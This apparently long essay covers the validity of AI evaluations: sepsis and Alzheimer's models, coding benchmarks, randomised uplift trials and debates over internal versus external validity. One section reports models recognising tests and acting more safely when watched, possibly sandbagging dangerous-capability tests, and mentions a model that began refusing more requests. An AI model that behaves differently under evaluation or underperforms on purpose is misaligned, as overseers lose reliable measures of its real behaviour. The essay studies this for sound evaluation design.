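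The second model fell from 0.97 to 0.81, and this drop may understate the problem. The outside collection had no mildly impaired patients, so the model only had to separate Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, which is normally easier. The same model also estimated scores on a short memory and thinking test. It explained 90% of the variation in scores in the original data (an R² of 0.90) and 25% in the outside data. R² can fall simply because the new patients are more alike. But if the model's typical error stayed the same, the spread of scores would have had to shrink to little more than a third of its original size to account for the whole fall, so the model's errors probably grew as well.

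### Ratings of bias and reporting checklists

*Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 studies of language models adapted for medical decisions. It rates each with PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging studies of prediction models. Reviewers answer questions about the patients and data, the predictors, the definition of the outcome, and the analysis, then rate the risk of bias as low, high or unclear. They separately rate *applicability*, or how well the study's patients and methods match the reviewers' question. The two ratings correspond roughly to internal and external validity.

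Patel and colleagues rated 25 of the 35 studies at high risk of bias, 9 as unclear and 1 as low. A high rating means that the study's design gives readers too little reason to trust the result, not that the result is wrong. Common reasons included unrepresentative patients, a lack of testing on outside data, and a failure to check *calibration*, which is whether, say, 80% of the patients given an 80% risk really have the disease. A lack of outside testing doesn't bias a result for the original hospital, so the count somewhat mixes internal and external validity.

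One of the reviewed studies did test its model on two outside groups. The model distinguished strokes from other conditions with 99.0% accuracy on the study's own data, and with 95.5% and 79.1% accuracy in the outside groups. It remained over 97% accurate at telling strokes caused by a blockage from those caused by bleeding. This may be because the two kinds of stroke look much the same everywhere, while the other conditions that resemble a stroke vary between hospitals.

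PROBAST+AI is for judging a study, whereas the TRIPOD checklists set out what researchers should report. TRIPOD+AI covers prediction models, and both Wong and Dutta followed it. TRIPOD-LLM adapts the approach to language models. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, recommend using it to plan a study as well as to write it up. Good reporting does not correct a flawed design. If researchers state that they used the test set to choose their model, readers can discount the score, but they still don't know how the model would have scored on a proper test.

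### Code that passes its tests

In software, researchers can compare test results with decisions that people make in ordinary work. A developer who wants to change a shared project submits a *pull request*, and maintainers decide whether to *merge* the change into the program. Maintainers care about things that SWE-bench's hidden tests do not measure. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that documentation, coding style and negotiation with reviewers accounted for 52.4% of the revisions to agents' pull requests.

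FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, is meant to close this gap by grading changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's own comparison. This grading is closer to what a software team needs to know, but it relies on judgments about what a maintainer would do rather than on actual merge decisions.

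Actual merges are hard to interpret as evidence of code quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study in which maintainers accepted most pull requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but nearly half only after human revision. It also cites a finding that most AI-written pull requests receive no human review. A merge without review is weak evidence that the code is good. In a 2014 study of 659,501 pull requests, an author's history with the project and connections to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did.

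Rejections are just as ambiguous. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 attempted repairs by five agents. Some failed because the repair was incomplete or did not pass the project's tests, and others because of timing or the way the project worked. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that rejected changes tended to be larger and that some duplicated other work or added features nobody wanted. An agent cannot make those last two mistakes on SWE-bench, because its tasks are assigned.

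Selection also biases merge rates. Developers choose which tasks to give an agent and can discard bad attempts before anyone else sees them, so a high merge rate may reflect these choices. In a fairer comparison, agents and human programmers would do the same tasks, and maintainers would review all the solutions without knowing who wrote them.

A benchmark that doesn't score documentation and style will overstate how much finished work an agent can deliver. It could still rank agents correctly if the agents that write the best repairs also write the best documentation. To check this, researchers would have to compare the benchmark's ranking with maintainers' decisions on the same tasks.

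### Models that recognise a test

Language models, like people, may behave differently when they recognise a test, a threat that Campbell and Stanley called reactive arrangements. Tests of whether a model will misbehave often have features that real requests lack, such as an invented company, unusually tidy files or an easy-to-find password.

In 2025, researchers found that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from ordinary use much better than chance, but less well than people. Developers also reported in 2025 and 2026 that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a scenario was probably a test. Neither measurement shows how often models actually recognize tests. A model may detect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and asking it directly whether something is a test may raise a possibility that would not otherwise have affected its answer.

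Recognising a test distorts a model's result only if it changes how the model behaves. There is some evidence that it does, since in some experiments models misbehaved more often after researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 10% of the situations it treats as real and 1% of those it treats as tests. It recognises 80% of tests, and mistakes 5% of real situations for tests. In testing, its rate of harmful behaviour would be

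0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

and in real use it would be

0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.6%

Adding more test items of the same kind would only measure the 2.8% more precisely.

Recognising tests can also distort comparisons between models. A second model with the same habits that recognised only 20% of the tests would score 8.2% and look about three times as dangerous as the first, although the two would behave alike in use. Recognition therefore also threatens internal validity, which supports the EU Code of Practice's decision to treat evasion of tests under that heading. Recognition can also lower performance, if a model that detects a test of dangerous abilities deliberately does badly.

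Discarding every item on which the model mentioned a test may bias the results, much as dropping patients who skipped their treatment can bias a trial. The remaining items may be unusual, for example because they offered the least incentive to misbehave. A better remedy is to make the test part of normal use, as Page did when studying teachers' written comments. For a language model, evaluators can score a sample of real requests or rebuild test scenarios from real files and conversations. However, serious misbehaviour may be rare in ordinary use, so they may need a very large sample to find any.

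### Designing a test on outside data

Data from several sites are more informative than a large amount from one. The four AUCs in Wong's study are each precise to about 0.01, because the health systems have so many patients. But a fifth system needs to know how much AUCs vary between systems, and the study has only four from which to estimate that. If AUCs across health systems follow a bell-shaped distribution, a rough 95% range for the fifth system's AUC is 0.71 to 1, the maximum. Data from more patients at the same four systems would hardly narrow this range.

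Researchers with data from several sites can train a model on all but one site, test it on the site left out, and repeat until each site has been left out once. Chekroud and colleagues did this with trials. The result is easier to interpret alongside the result from a random split with training and test sets of the same size. If both scores are low, the model is weak everywhere. If the model scores badly only on the left-out sites, the sites probably differ in some way that affects its performance. Hieronymus and colleagues made this comparison with their 18 trials, and for 16 of them the left-out result was within the range expected from random samples.

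Tests on later data show whether a model goes out of date, but researchers should avoid changing the place at the same time. Funnell and colleagues could separate the effects of time and place by scoring later records from counties in the training data separately from those from new counties. Dutta and colleagues trained their model on patients from early 2023 and tested it in the same hospitals between March and August 2024. They found no decline in weekly AUC during that period.

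A model with a good overall score can perform worse in some subgroups. McKinney and colleagues recommend choosing subgroups in advance, including those defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity. In Dutta's study, the largest differences were between types of visit. Under the definition that gave an overall AUC of 0.89, the AUC was 0.75 for patients admitted to hospital through the emergency department. Two-thirds of all visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, nearly all without sepsis, and a model can easily rank most of them at lower risk than a gravely ill patient. Identifying sepsis among patients sick enough to be admitted is harder, and more useful to ward doctors.

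In Dutta and colleagues' silent trial, the model scored patients in real time, but doctors and nurses did not see the scores. This matters because an alert can change the outcome it predicts. A doctor who sees one may order cultures and antibiotics, which count towards some definitions of sepsis, so an alert can look correct because of the orders it prompted. The four health systems in Wong's study were already using the alerts, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, although the rate of recorded sepsis did not rise. A silent trial avoids this problem but cannot show whether the alerts would help patients. McKinney and colleagues therefore place silent trials between tests on old records and randomised trials.

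A silent trial of a language model can use real requests as they arrive, which leaves the model fewer signs that it is being tested. McKinney and colleagues also advise evaluators to keep the model's version fixed and to take cases consecutively, so that nobody can favour the clear-cut ones.

Even a careful trial measures a model's performance only during the period of the trial. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) followed the first Epic model as COVID-19 arrived. The share of patients for whom it raised alerts each day rose from 9% three weeks before each hospital's first case to 21% three weeks after. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained.

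The study did not measure accuracy, and the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. Counting alerts requires no diagnosis or labelling, so a hospital can do it every day and notice a sudden change quickly. But to find out whether the model has become less accurate, the hospital has to check a sample of patients' records, including those of patients who never triggered an alert.

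## Randomised trials of people working with AI

To find out whether sepsis alerts help patients, researchers have to show the alerts to some doctors and hide them from others. Trials that measure how much access to an AI system changes what people can do are now called *human uplift studies*, although access sometimes makes people do worse. The treatment is access to AI, and in most of these studies researchers assign it at random. Internal validity concerns whether access caused the difference between the groups.

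A model's score when tested alone can be a poor guide to how well people do with its help. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to decide what condition might explain the symptoms in medical scenarios, drawn from a set of ten, and what to do about it. Participants were randomly assigned to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, any source they liked. Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases respectively, no better than the control group.

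The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. According to a press release from Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Benchmark questions usually supply all the relevant facts, so they cannot test whether users would provide those facts correctly.

Because participants were randomly assigned, the result is probably due to the models rather than to differences between the people using them. The control group could search the web, so the trial shows that the chatbots were no better than what people would otherwise have used, not that they were useless. Its external validity is weaker because participants read about symptoms in a scenario, so they couldn't answer some questions that a person with real pain could. Ten scenarios are also a small sample of illnesses,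 however many people read them, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details.

Guidance on running such trials is recent. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers both uplift studies and benchmarks of general-purpose AI (GPAI). It groups its suggestions by stage of a study (design, implementation, execution and documentation) and has the same three aims as the EU Code of Practice: internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) is more detailed, with 33 guidelines that each include practical steps, a reason and the kinds of validity it protects. The guidelines are based on Shadish, Cook and Campbell's four kinds of validity, plus a fifth principle that outsiders should be able to check and repeat the work. Nobody has yet tested whether following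 them improves studies.

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) drew on interviews with researchers about their practical experience of running uplift studies. They approached 53 researchers who had run such studies or were running them, and 16 agreed to be interviewed. The interviews covered 16 studies, including three that the researchers did not expect to publish, and produced a list of nine common problems. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the list may miss problems that arise inside companies.

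### AI-specific threats to internal validity

In these trials, *contamination* means that control participants use AI anyway. (The same word describes test questions in training data.) Anyone with a phone can open a chatbot, whereas patients in the control group of a drug trial usually can't get the drug. If AI helps, contamination makes it look less helpful than it is. The guidelines recommend tracking use with activity logs, browser extensions or screen recordings. Some of the practitioners suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI websites, or offering an amnesty at the end so that people could admit to cheating without penalty. However, excluding those who confess would remove people from only one group and undo part of the randomisation, so it is safer to keep them and use their answers to estimate how common cheating was.

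*Spillover* can happen even if everyone follows the rules. An employee with AI may share a useful template with a colleague who has none. The remedy is to randomise whole teams or classes, but this makes the estimate less precise because teammates tend to perform alike. If each team has *m* members and the correlation between teammates' results is ρ, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of

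1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

If a trial randomises whole teams of ten, and outcomes within a team have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the estimated effect is 1.9 times what it would be if the same people were randomised individually. A trial of 200 people in 20 teams therefore provides about as much information as a trial of 105 people randomised individually.

A company may also update the model during the trial. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests than it did when the team designed its experiment. If an update reaches all the AI users at once, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result applies to a changing product. If it reaches some users before others, people in the same group receive different treatments. The remedy is to keep the same model version for the whole trial and record it, which requires the company's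 cooperation. Of the nine problems, Paskov and colleagues consider only this one specific to language models. The others are familiar from older trials, although AI makes several harder to solve.

Participants know whether they have a chatbot, so the trial cannot be blinded like a placebo-controlled drug trial. Control participants may become discouraged, or work harder to prove that they can manage without AI. The guidelines recommend giving the control group the same interface with the AI features switched off, and hiding from graders which group produced each piece of work. These steps prevent differences in interface or grading from biasing the comparison, but they do not prevent bias from differences in effort.

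### The effect of being assigned AI and the effect of using it

The remaining threat is uneven compliance, since some people given AI will not use it. Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 people to each group and counts how many complete a task.

| Assigned group | Completed, among those who used AI | Completed, among those who did not | Completed, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 410 of 700 | 60 of 300 | 470 of 1,000 |
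| No AI | 80 of 100 | 330 of 900 | 410 of 1,000 |

The effect of being *assigned* AI is 47% − 41%, or 6 percentage points. This intention-to-treat estimate counts everyone in their assigned group.

When only the people who followed instructions are compared, most of the difference between the groups comes from selection. Of those assigned AI who used it, 58.6% completed the task, compared with 36.7% of those assigned no AI who went without, a difference of 22 points. This comparison drops the 300 people who ignored the AI, who were weak performers, but keeps similar people in the control group. It also drops the 100 control participants who used AI anyway, most of whom did well.

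A better estimate of the effect of *using* AI divides the effect of assignment by the difference in use that assignment produced:

6 / (0.7 − 0.1) = 10 percentage points

Random assignment changed AI use for only 60% of participants, so those participants must account for the whole 6-point difference. The calculation assumes that assignment affects results only through AI use, and that nobody uses AI because they were told not to. The first assumption would be false if, for example, control participants were discouraged by their assignment and did worse as a result.

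The guidelines make the effect of assignment the main result and the effect of use, which they call the complier-average causal effect, a secondary check. A company considering whether to buy AI for all its staff needs the 6-point effect of assignment, because some of its staff, like some trial participants, won't use it. The 10-point effect of use is more relevant to someone deciding whether to start using AI, but it excludes people who would use AI regardless of their assignment, who may be the most skilled at it.

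### A stricter threshold and larger samples

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if *p* is below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least as large would arise less than 5% of the time if the treatment had no effect. For new claims about the effects of AI, the guidelines lower this threshold to 0.005, because the field is young and an early false result could set a bad precedent. They allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people in each group.

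The stricter threshold requires more participants. For a trial with two equal groups, the number needed in each is roughly

*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

where *d* is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, *z*₁ depends on the threshold (1.96 for 0.05 and 2.81 for 0.005), and *z*₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The guidelines suggest planning for a *d* of 0.3 to 0.4 when no better estimate exists.

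| True effect (*d*) | People per group at 0.05 | People per group at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 99 | 167 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 296 |

The sample has to be about 70% larger. Testing whether AI helps one type of person more than another takes about four times as many people as measuring the average effect.

Few studies are that large. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants. With 55 people in each group and a true effect of 0.4, a trial would have about a 55% chance of reaching the 0.05 threshold and a 24% chance of reaching 0.005.

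*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes, after trying out a protocol on volunteers, that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour. It argues that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Such descriptions are useful for finding out why AI helped or failed, but without a reasonably large comparison group it is hard to tell whether people would have succeeded without AI.

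The threshold reduces false alarms, but it also makes researchers more likely to miss real effects unless they use a larger sample. That may be acceptable in a study of office work, but in a study of dangerous skills, missing a real effect could be worse than a false alarm. The guidelines partly address this by recommending that researchers report effect sizes with confidence intervals and treat *p* as a matter of degree, so that a result with *p* = 0.02 counts as suggestive evidence, not as no effect.

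### Volunteers, short tasks and replaced models

Participants in uplift studies are mostly people whom researchers could easily reach. One practitioner studied AI in legal work with law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Studies of misuse have a worse problem, since researchers cannot recruit actual attackers, and the students or professionals who stand in for them have different motives. Volunteers may also have unusual experience with AI. A practitioner from an AI company expected complete beginners to gain little from AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months' practice. A trial's result can therefore become outdated even if the model stays the same. The guidelines ask researchers to define the target population by subject expertise and familiarity with AI, and to report how closely the participants match it.

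Tasks are often short and self-contained, because long, open-ended ones are expensive and hard to grade. An hour-long experiment can't show whether people gradually learn from AI or come to depend on it. In studies of misuse, researchers usually have to pick one route to a harmful goal, and finding that AI gives no benefit on that route does not rule out a benefit on others.

AI models change faster than researchers can finish trials of them. Developers can rerun a benchmark on a new model in hours, but repeating a trial requires recruiting new participants. Under the guidelines, researchers should therefore specify the participants, tasks, AI system, comparison and period for each claim, and state that any broader claim needs more evidence. This makes the claim accurate, but does not help readers who want to know about newer models.

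### Experienced software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the best-known trials, run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and a simulated coin toss decided for nearly every task whether they could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to shorten the work by 24% and afterwards believed it had shortened it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

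Randomising tasks instead of people meant that each developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers could not easily explain the result. The developers also defined the tasks before the coin toss, which stopped them from choosing easier work once they knew they had AI. The tasks with AI still turned out slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Adjusting for difficulty reduced the difference in average time from 34% to 19%.

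Compliance was good but imperfect. In the screen recordings that the researchers labelled, developers did not use AI in 16.4% of the cases where they were allowed to, and 3 of 54 recordings showed breaches of the ban. If those rates held throughout the trial, *using* AI lengthened a task by roughly a quarter. The evidence for a slowdown is moderate. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, which implies a *p* of about 0.03. That is below the usual threshold but above the one in the 2026 guidelines.

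The result has good internal validity but applies to a narrow population. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers knew them so well that AI had little to add. Becker and colleagues warn that programmers starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code might gain a lot. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant recalled not submitting work that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The study may therefore have excluded the tasks on which AI helped most, though this does not bias the comparison between submitted tasks.

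This selection became a serious problem in the follow-up trial, which METR began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16 people) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, from the first group (10 people) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, newly recruited (47 people) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

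Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Others refused to take part, and METR had made recruitment harder by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than these figures, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much larger.

Most of this selection happened before randomisation, so it harms external validity. Other problems harmed internal validity. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the slowest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was. Developers who ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

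*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, examined how much selection might have affected the estimated time saving. The average saving in METR's data was about 6%. The reanalysis raised this to 20% with assumptions chosen to favour large savings, so the higher figure illustrates the possible effect of selection and is not a best estimate.

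METR has considered assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise. Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI. METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work around March 2026, and it calls surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. Self-reports can be wrong, as in the first trial, where developers believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

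### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied whether AI helps novices do practical laboratory work, a question that matters for biosecurity. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on a set of tasks. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet only. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

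This is only weak evidence that AI made no difference. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI more than doubling the chance of success or cutting it by three-quarters. People with AI did get further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by about 40%, though the uncertainty range included no effect.

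In one of the individual tasks, the result depended on who was counted. Among everyone randomised, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the control group succeeded (*p* = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (*p* = 0.025). The first comparison is safer because it keeps the groups as they were randomly assigned. The second is probably not badly biased here, since it excludes 13 people from one group and 12 from the other, but reporting it alone would have made the evidence look stronger.

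The trial's internal validity is otherwise strong. The researchers blocked AI for the control group on both the laptops and the network. Only 4 of the 76 control participants reported using it, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. The people who judged success did not know who had used AI.

Some of this control made the trial less realistic. The researchers blocked email and messaging so that participants could not ask a knowledgeable friend for help. They also gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, which most novices would not get, and used models without some of their usual safety filters. Removing those filters suits a study of the worst case, but would exaggerate how much a product with the filters on would help.

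The trial may also underestimate what the models could do for a more skilled user. In a post on lessons from the trial, METR (2026) points out that the results depended on both the models and the participants' ability to use them. For instance, about 40% of the AI users never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model find a mistake.

Four new leading models came out during the trial. The post proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper benchmarks, which developers can run on every model, still predict what people can do. Some models would then be in use for months before a trial could reveal a problem, so the plan makes sense only if the company can tighten a model's safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated cost of one leading biology benchmark, but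 it took a team of four more than a year.

### Realism against control

METR's follow-up shows how a realistic design can weaken a trial. Developers chose their own tasks in the first trial, which made it more like ordinary work than most programming experiments. Once developers had come to rely on AI, the same freedom let them keep the tasks best suited to AI out of the second trial. Giving everyone a fixed set of tasks would prevent this, but researchers would then choose the tasks, which would probably be shorter and tidier than real ones.

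Fixing the model version has a similar drawback. It gives all participants the same treatment, but ordinary users receive updates, so few people may still use the fixed version by the end of a long trial. A short trial is less exposed to updates, spillover and cheating, but can't show what happens once people have learned to use AI well. Rewarding good results makes participants try as hard as they would at work, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

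One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested studying AI tools as companies release them. A company often can't give a new tool to everybody at once, so it could choose by lottery which customers or offices get it first. Researchers could then compare users with and without access as they do their usual work, without recruiting volunteers. If the company instead sets the order by region or type of customer, the early and late groups may differ from the start. Even with a lottery, people who are waiting can use a rival product. The comparison also ends when they get access, so it can measure only effects that appear before then.

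## Whether internal validity must come first

Researchers who have to choose between control and realism often choose control, because they believe that internal validity comes first. Campbell and Stanley called it the "sine qua non", the thing an experiment cannot do without. Elangovan and colleagues, in the caption to a diagram, call internal validity "a mandatory precursor for any form of external generalization". The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

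1. External validity concerns whether a finding established in one study also holds elsewhere.
2. A study without internal validity has not established a finding.
3. Researchers therefore have to settle internal validity before they can ask about external validity.

Cook and Shadish say that Campbell and Stanley also had a practical reason for putting internal validity first. Finding out where a relationship holds is wasted effort if the relationship later turns out not to be causal. If the fall of France, rather than Nazi propaganda, changed the attitudes of Collier's students, there is no point in asking whether the propaganda would have the same effect on other students.

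People who accept the conclusion that internal validity must come first may mean it as a rule of logic (no result can be externally valid unless it is internally valid), as an order of work (check internal validity first), or as advice about where problems are easiest to fix.

### Two definitions of external validity

Whether the first premise is true depends on the definition of external validity. *External Validity and Evaluation Research* (Bernstein, Bohrnstedt and Borgatta, 1975) defines it as the degree to which a study's results generalise to a larger population, and infers that any threat to internal validity also threatens external validity.

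*Target Validity and the Hierarchy of Study Designs* (Westreich, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses a narrower definition of external validity. A result is externally valid if the true effect among the people studied equals the true effect in the target population, even if the researchers measured that effect incorrectly. Suppose a researcher draws a large random sample of a country's teachers, then lets them choose whether to use a new method. The comparison between users and non-users is unsound, but the method's true effect in the sample is close to its true effect in the country. By this definition, the study has external validity without internal validity, so external validity does not logically require internal validity.

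The rule also fits badly with the common belief that researchers must trade internal validity against external validity. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller (2010), in *Why a Trade-Off?*, point out that many writers hold this belief while also calling internal validity a prerequisite for external validity. If a study had no external validity without internal validity, nobody could gain external validity by giving up internal validity. The two beliefs are compatible if validity comes in degrees and a study needs only a minimum of internal validity, above which researchers can trade one for the other. But then internal validity only has to reach that minimum and doesn't have to be settled first.

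### Finding a cause and knowing where it applies

Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, argue that internal validity establishes very little by itself. They imagine a laboratory that wants more people to turn up for jury service in Riverside County, California. Half of the people summoned, chosen at random, get an ordinary reminder postcard, and the rest get one that mentions fines and imprisonment. The second postcard raises turnout by 10%, and the laboratory announces that enforcement messages cause juror turnout. It then repeats the experiment in neighboring, richer Orange County and finds no effect.

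The announcement could be wrong in four ways. The threat might not be the cause, since the second postcard also had a longer text. The measured outcome might not be turnout, if the clerk recorded excused absences as attendance. The link might not be causal, if people who already planned to attend happened to get the threatening postcard. Or the effect might occur only in places like Riverside. Internal validity rules out only the third error. Unless the other three are also ruled out, the laboratory can report only that "whatever it was we did" affected "whatever it was we measured", at one time and place.

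Esterling and colleagues conclude that no kind of validity "stands separate and prior". In a blog post about their article, *New in Print* (2025), Schwitzgebel compares internal, external and construct validity to equal legs of a stool and calls internal validity alone "literally meaningless".

That goes too far. The Riverside court could send the same postcard next month without knowing which part of it works. It would have to assume that a month makes no difference, a much smaller assumption than the one behind the laboratory's announcement. Besides, a general claim may need all three kinds of validity even if researchers can check one before the others.

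In *A note on Campbell's distinction between internal and external validity*, Hammersley (1991) makes the related objection that the distinction falsely assumes researchers can discover a causal relationship separately from asking whether it applies to other cases.

This objection is particularly strong for language models. Elangovan and colleagues treat a score as internally valid if the model achieved it by learning the task. But the claim that a model has learned to recognise complaints is a prediction about how it would respond to emails it has not seen, including emails without the usual clues. An evaluator can't confirm this prediction from the original score and has to test the model on new or altered emails. McCoy and colleagues found an internal fault this way when they wrote a new test set and BERT's failures on it showed that the model relied on shortcuts.

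Jiménez-Buedo and Miller found a similar overlap in an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, which introduced fines for parents who collected their children late from day-care centres in one city. Lateness increased and stayed higher after the fines ended. A critic could doubt the internal validity, because parents might have learned that other centres charged nothing and come late in protest, although this would not easily explain why they kept coming late after the fines stopped. A critic could also doubt the external validity, because the result might depend on the size of the fine or on local attitudes to rules. Repeating the experiment with small variations in other places would help answer both doubts.

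### Cronbach's objection

The educational psychologist Lee Cronbach objected in 1982 to the priority researchers gave to internal validity, arguing that a sound answer is worth little if nobody will face the question. According to Cook and Shadish, Cronbach thought that this priority reflected scientists' own cautious standards, and that many people who shape policy would accept more doubt about whether a programme worked in return for knowing where it might work. Chelimsky published evidence in 1987 that US federal officials did not have this preference, but as of 1994 nobody had studied state or local officials.

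A problem with volunteers supports Cronbach's side better than officials' preferences do, since what officials prefer doesn't settle what they ought to prefer. Experimenters often describe all the treatments to people and randomise only those who agree to accept whichever one they are assigned. This prevents refusals from unbalancing the groups, but it excludes people with a strong preference. Heckman and Hotz asked in 1988 how useful a firm causal conclusion is if it applies only to people who don't mind which treatment they get, since believing in a treatment may be part of what makes it work. METR's second trial had this problem when developers refused to work without AI. Even a perfect comparison among the remaining developers could have left out the people who gained most.

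Cronbach's objection is about the value of an answer, so it does not affect the rule of logic. An obvious reply is that a wrong answer to the right question can do more harm than a correct answer to an irrelevant one. Whether it does depends largely on the size of the error.

Part of the dispute is about what the terms mean. Cronbach used "internal validity" for the inference from the particular people, treatments, measurements and settings in a study to the broader classes they represent, and "external validity" for the further inference to classes that clearly differ from those studied. Cronbach's internal validity therefore includes much of what Campbell called external validity, so putting it first would mean something quite different from putting Campbell's internal validity first.

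### A shortcut that keeps working

A model can also perform well on new data for the wrong reason. Take the program that goes only by the signature "FROM-ORG-A". If half the emails come from each organisation, and the shares of positive emails are *a* at organisation A and *b* at organisation B, then

accuracy = ½*a* + ½(1 − *b*)

With *a* at 90% and *b* at 10%, the program scores 90%, and it will keep doing so as long as the signature and the difference in service persist.

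If organisation B improves its service until 60% of its emails are positive, the signature program's accuracy falls to 65%. If instead organisation A changes its email system and the signature disappears, the program labels every email negative and scores 50%. The simpler model in the original example, which relied on words such as "great", scored 75%. If it handles positive and negative emails equally well, it should stay near 75% in both cases. While the signature remains, the signature program is more accurate than the simpler model as long as fewer than 40% of organisation B's emails are positive.

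Suppose nothing changes for a year and the program scores 90% every month. Whether this is external validity or luck depends on what the evaluator concluded at the start. If the evaluator concluded that the program labels these organisations' emails with 90% accuracy, that was true throughout the year, so the conclusion was externally valid for that period. The 90% score would also fit the EU Code of Practice's definition of an externally valid result, a proxy for behaviour outside the test. But if the evaluator concluded that the program recognises how customers feel, that was false from the start, however long the good scores continued.

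The program's success depended on two fairly stable facts, so it was not luck in the way that a run of heads is. But an evaluator who had never noticed the signature could not have known that. Their only reason to expect another good month would have been that the previous months were good, and they could not have told from the scores which changes to worry about.

If an evaluator had deleted the signature from a few emails and seen the model's labels change, they would know what to monitor. They could ask organisation A to give notice of any change to its email system, and label a small sample of organisation B's emails each month to see whether customers were becoming happier. Knowing why the model scores well helps the evaluator predict when the score will fall, though it does not make the score last longer.

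All models rely on some pattern that could change. Spurious correlations can make a model useless beyond its test set, as Elangovan and colleagues warn, but they don't always, since a pattern such as a company's signature may well outlast one such as a slang word. The advantage of a heuristic such as treating "good" as positive is that people who know the language can guess where it will fail.

### Total error in the target population

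Westreich and colleagues propose judging a study by its total error for a particular target population. They call a result *target valid* if this error, the target bias, is zero. It is the sum of two parts:

target bias = (study's estimate − truth in the sample) + (truth in the sample − truth in the target population)

The first bracket is the internal error and the second is the external error. Westreich and colleagues describe an official who has results from a well-run trial in an unusual population and from a possibly confounded comparison in a representative one. Either result could be closer to the truth, although the convention is to prefer the trial.

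The same sum works for a model's accuracy. Recall the two hospitals where a model's true accuracy on doctors' notes was 88% and 70.5%. Suppose the second hospital doesn't know its own figure and has two test results. One is a clean test on the first hospital's notes. The other uses a random sample of its own notes, but a tenth of them were in the model's training data, and the model gets all of those right. Its score is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 70.5%, or about 73.5%. Ignoring chance variation, the errors are:

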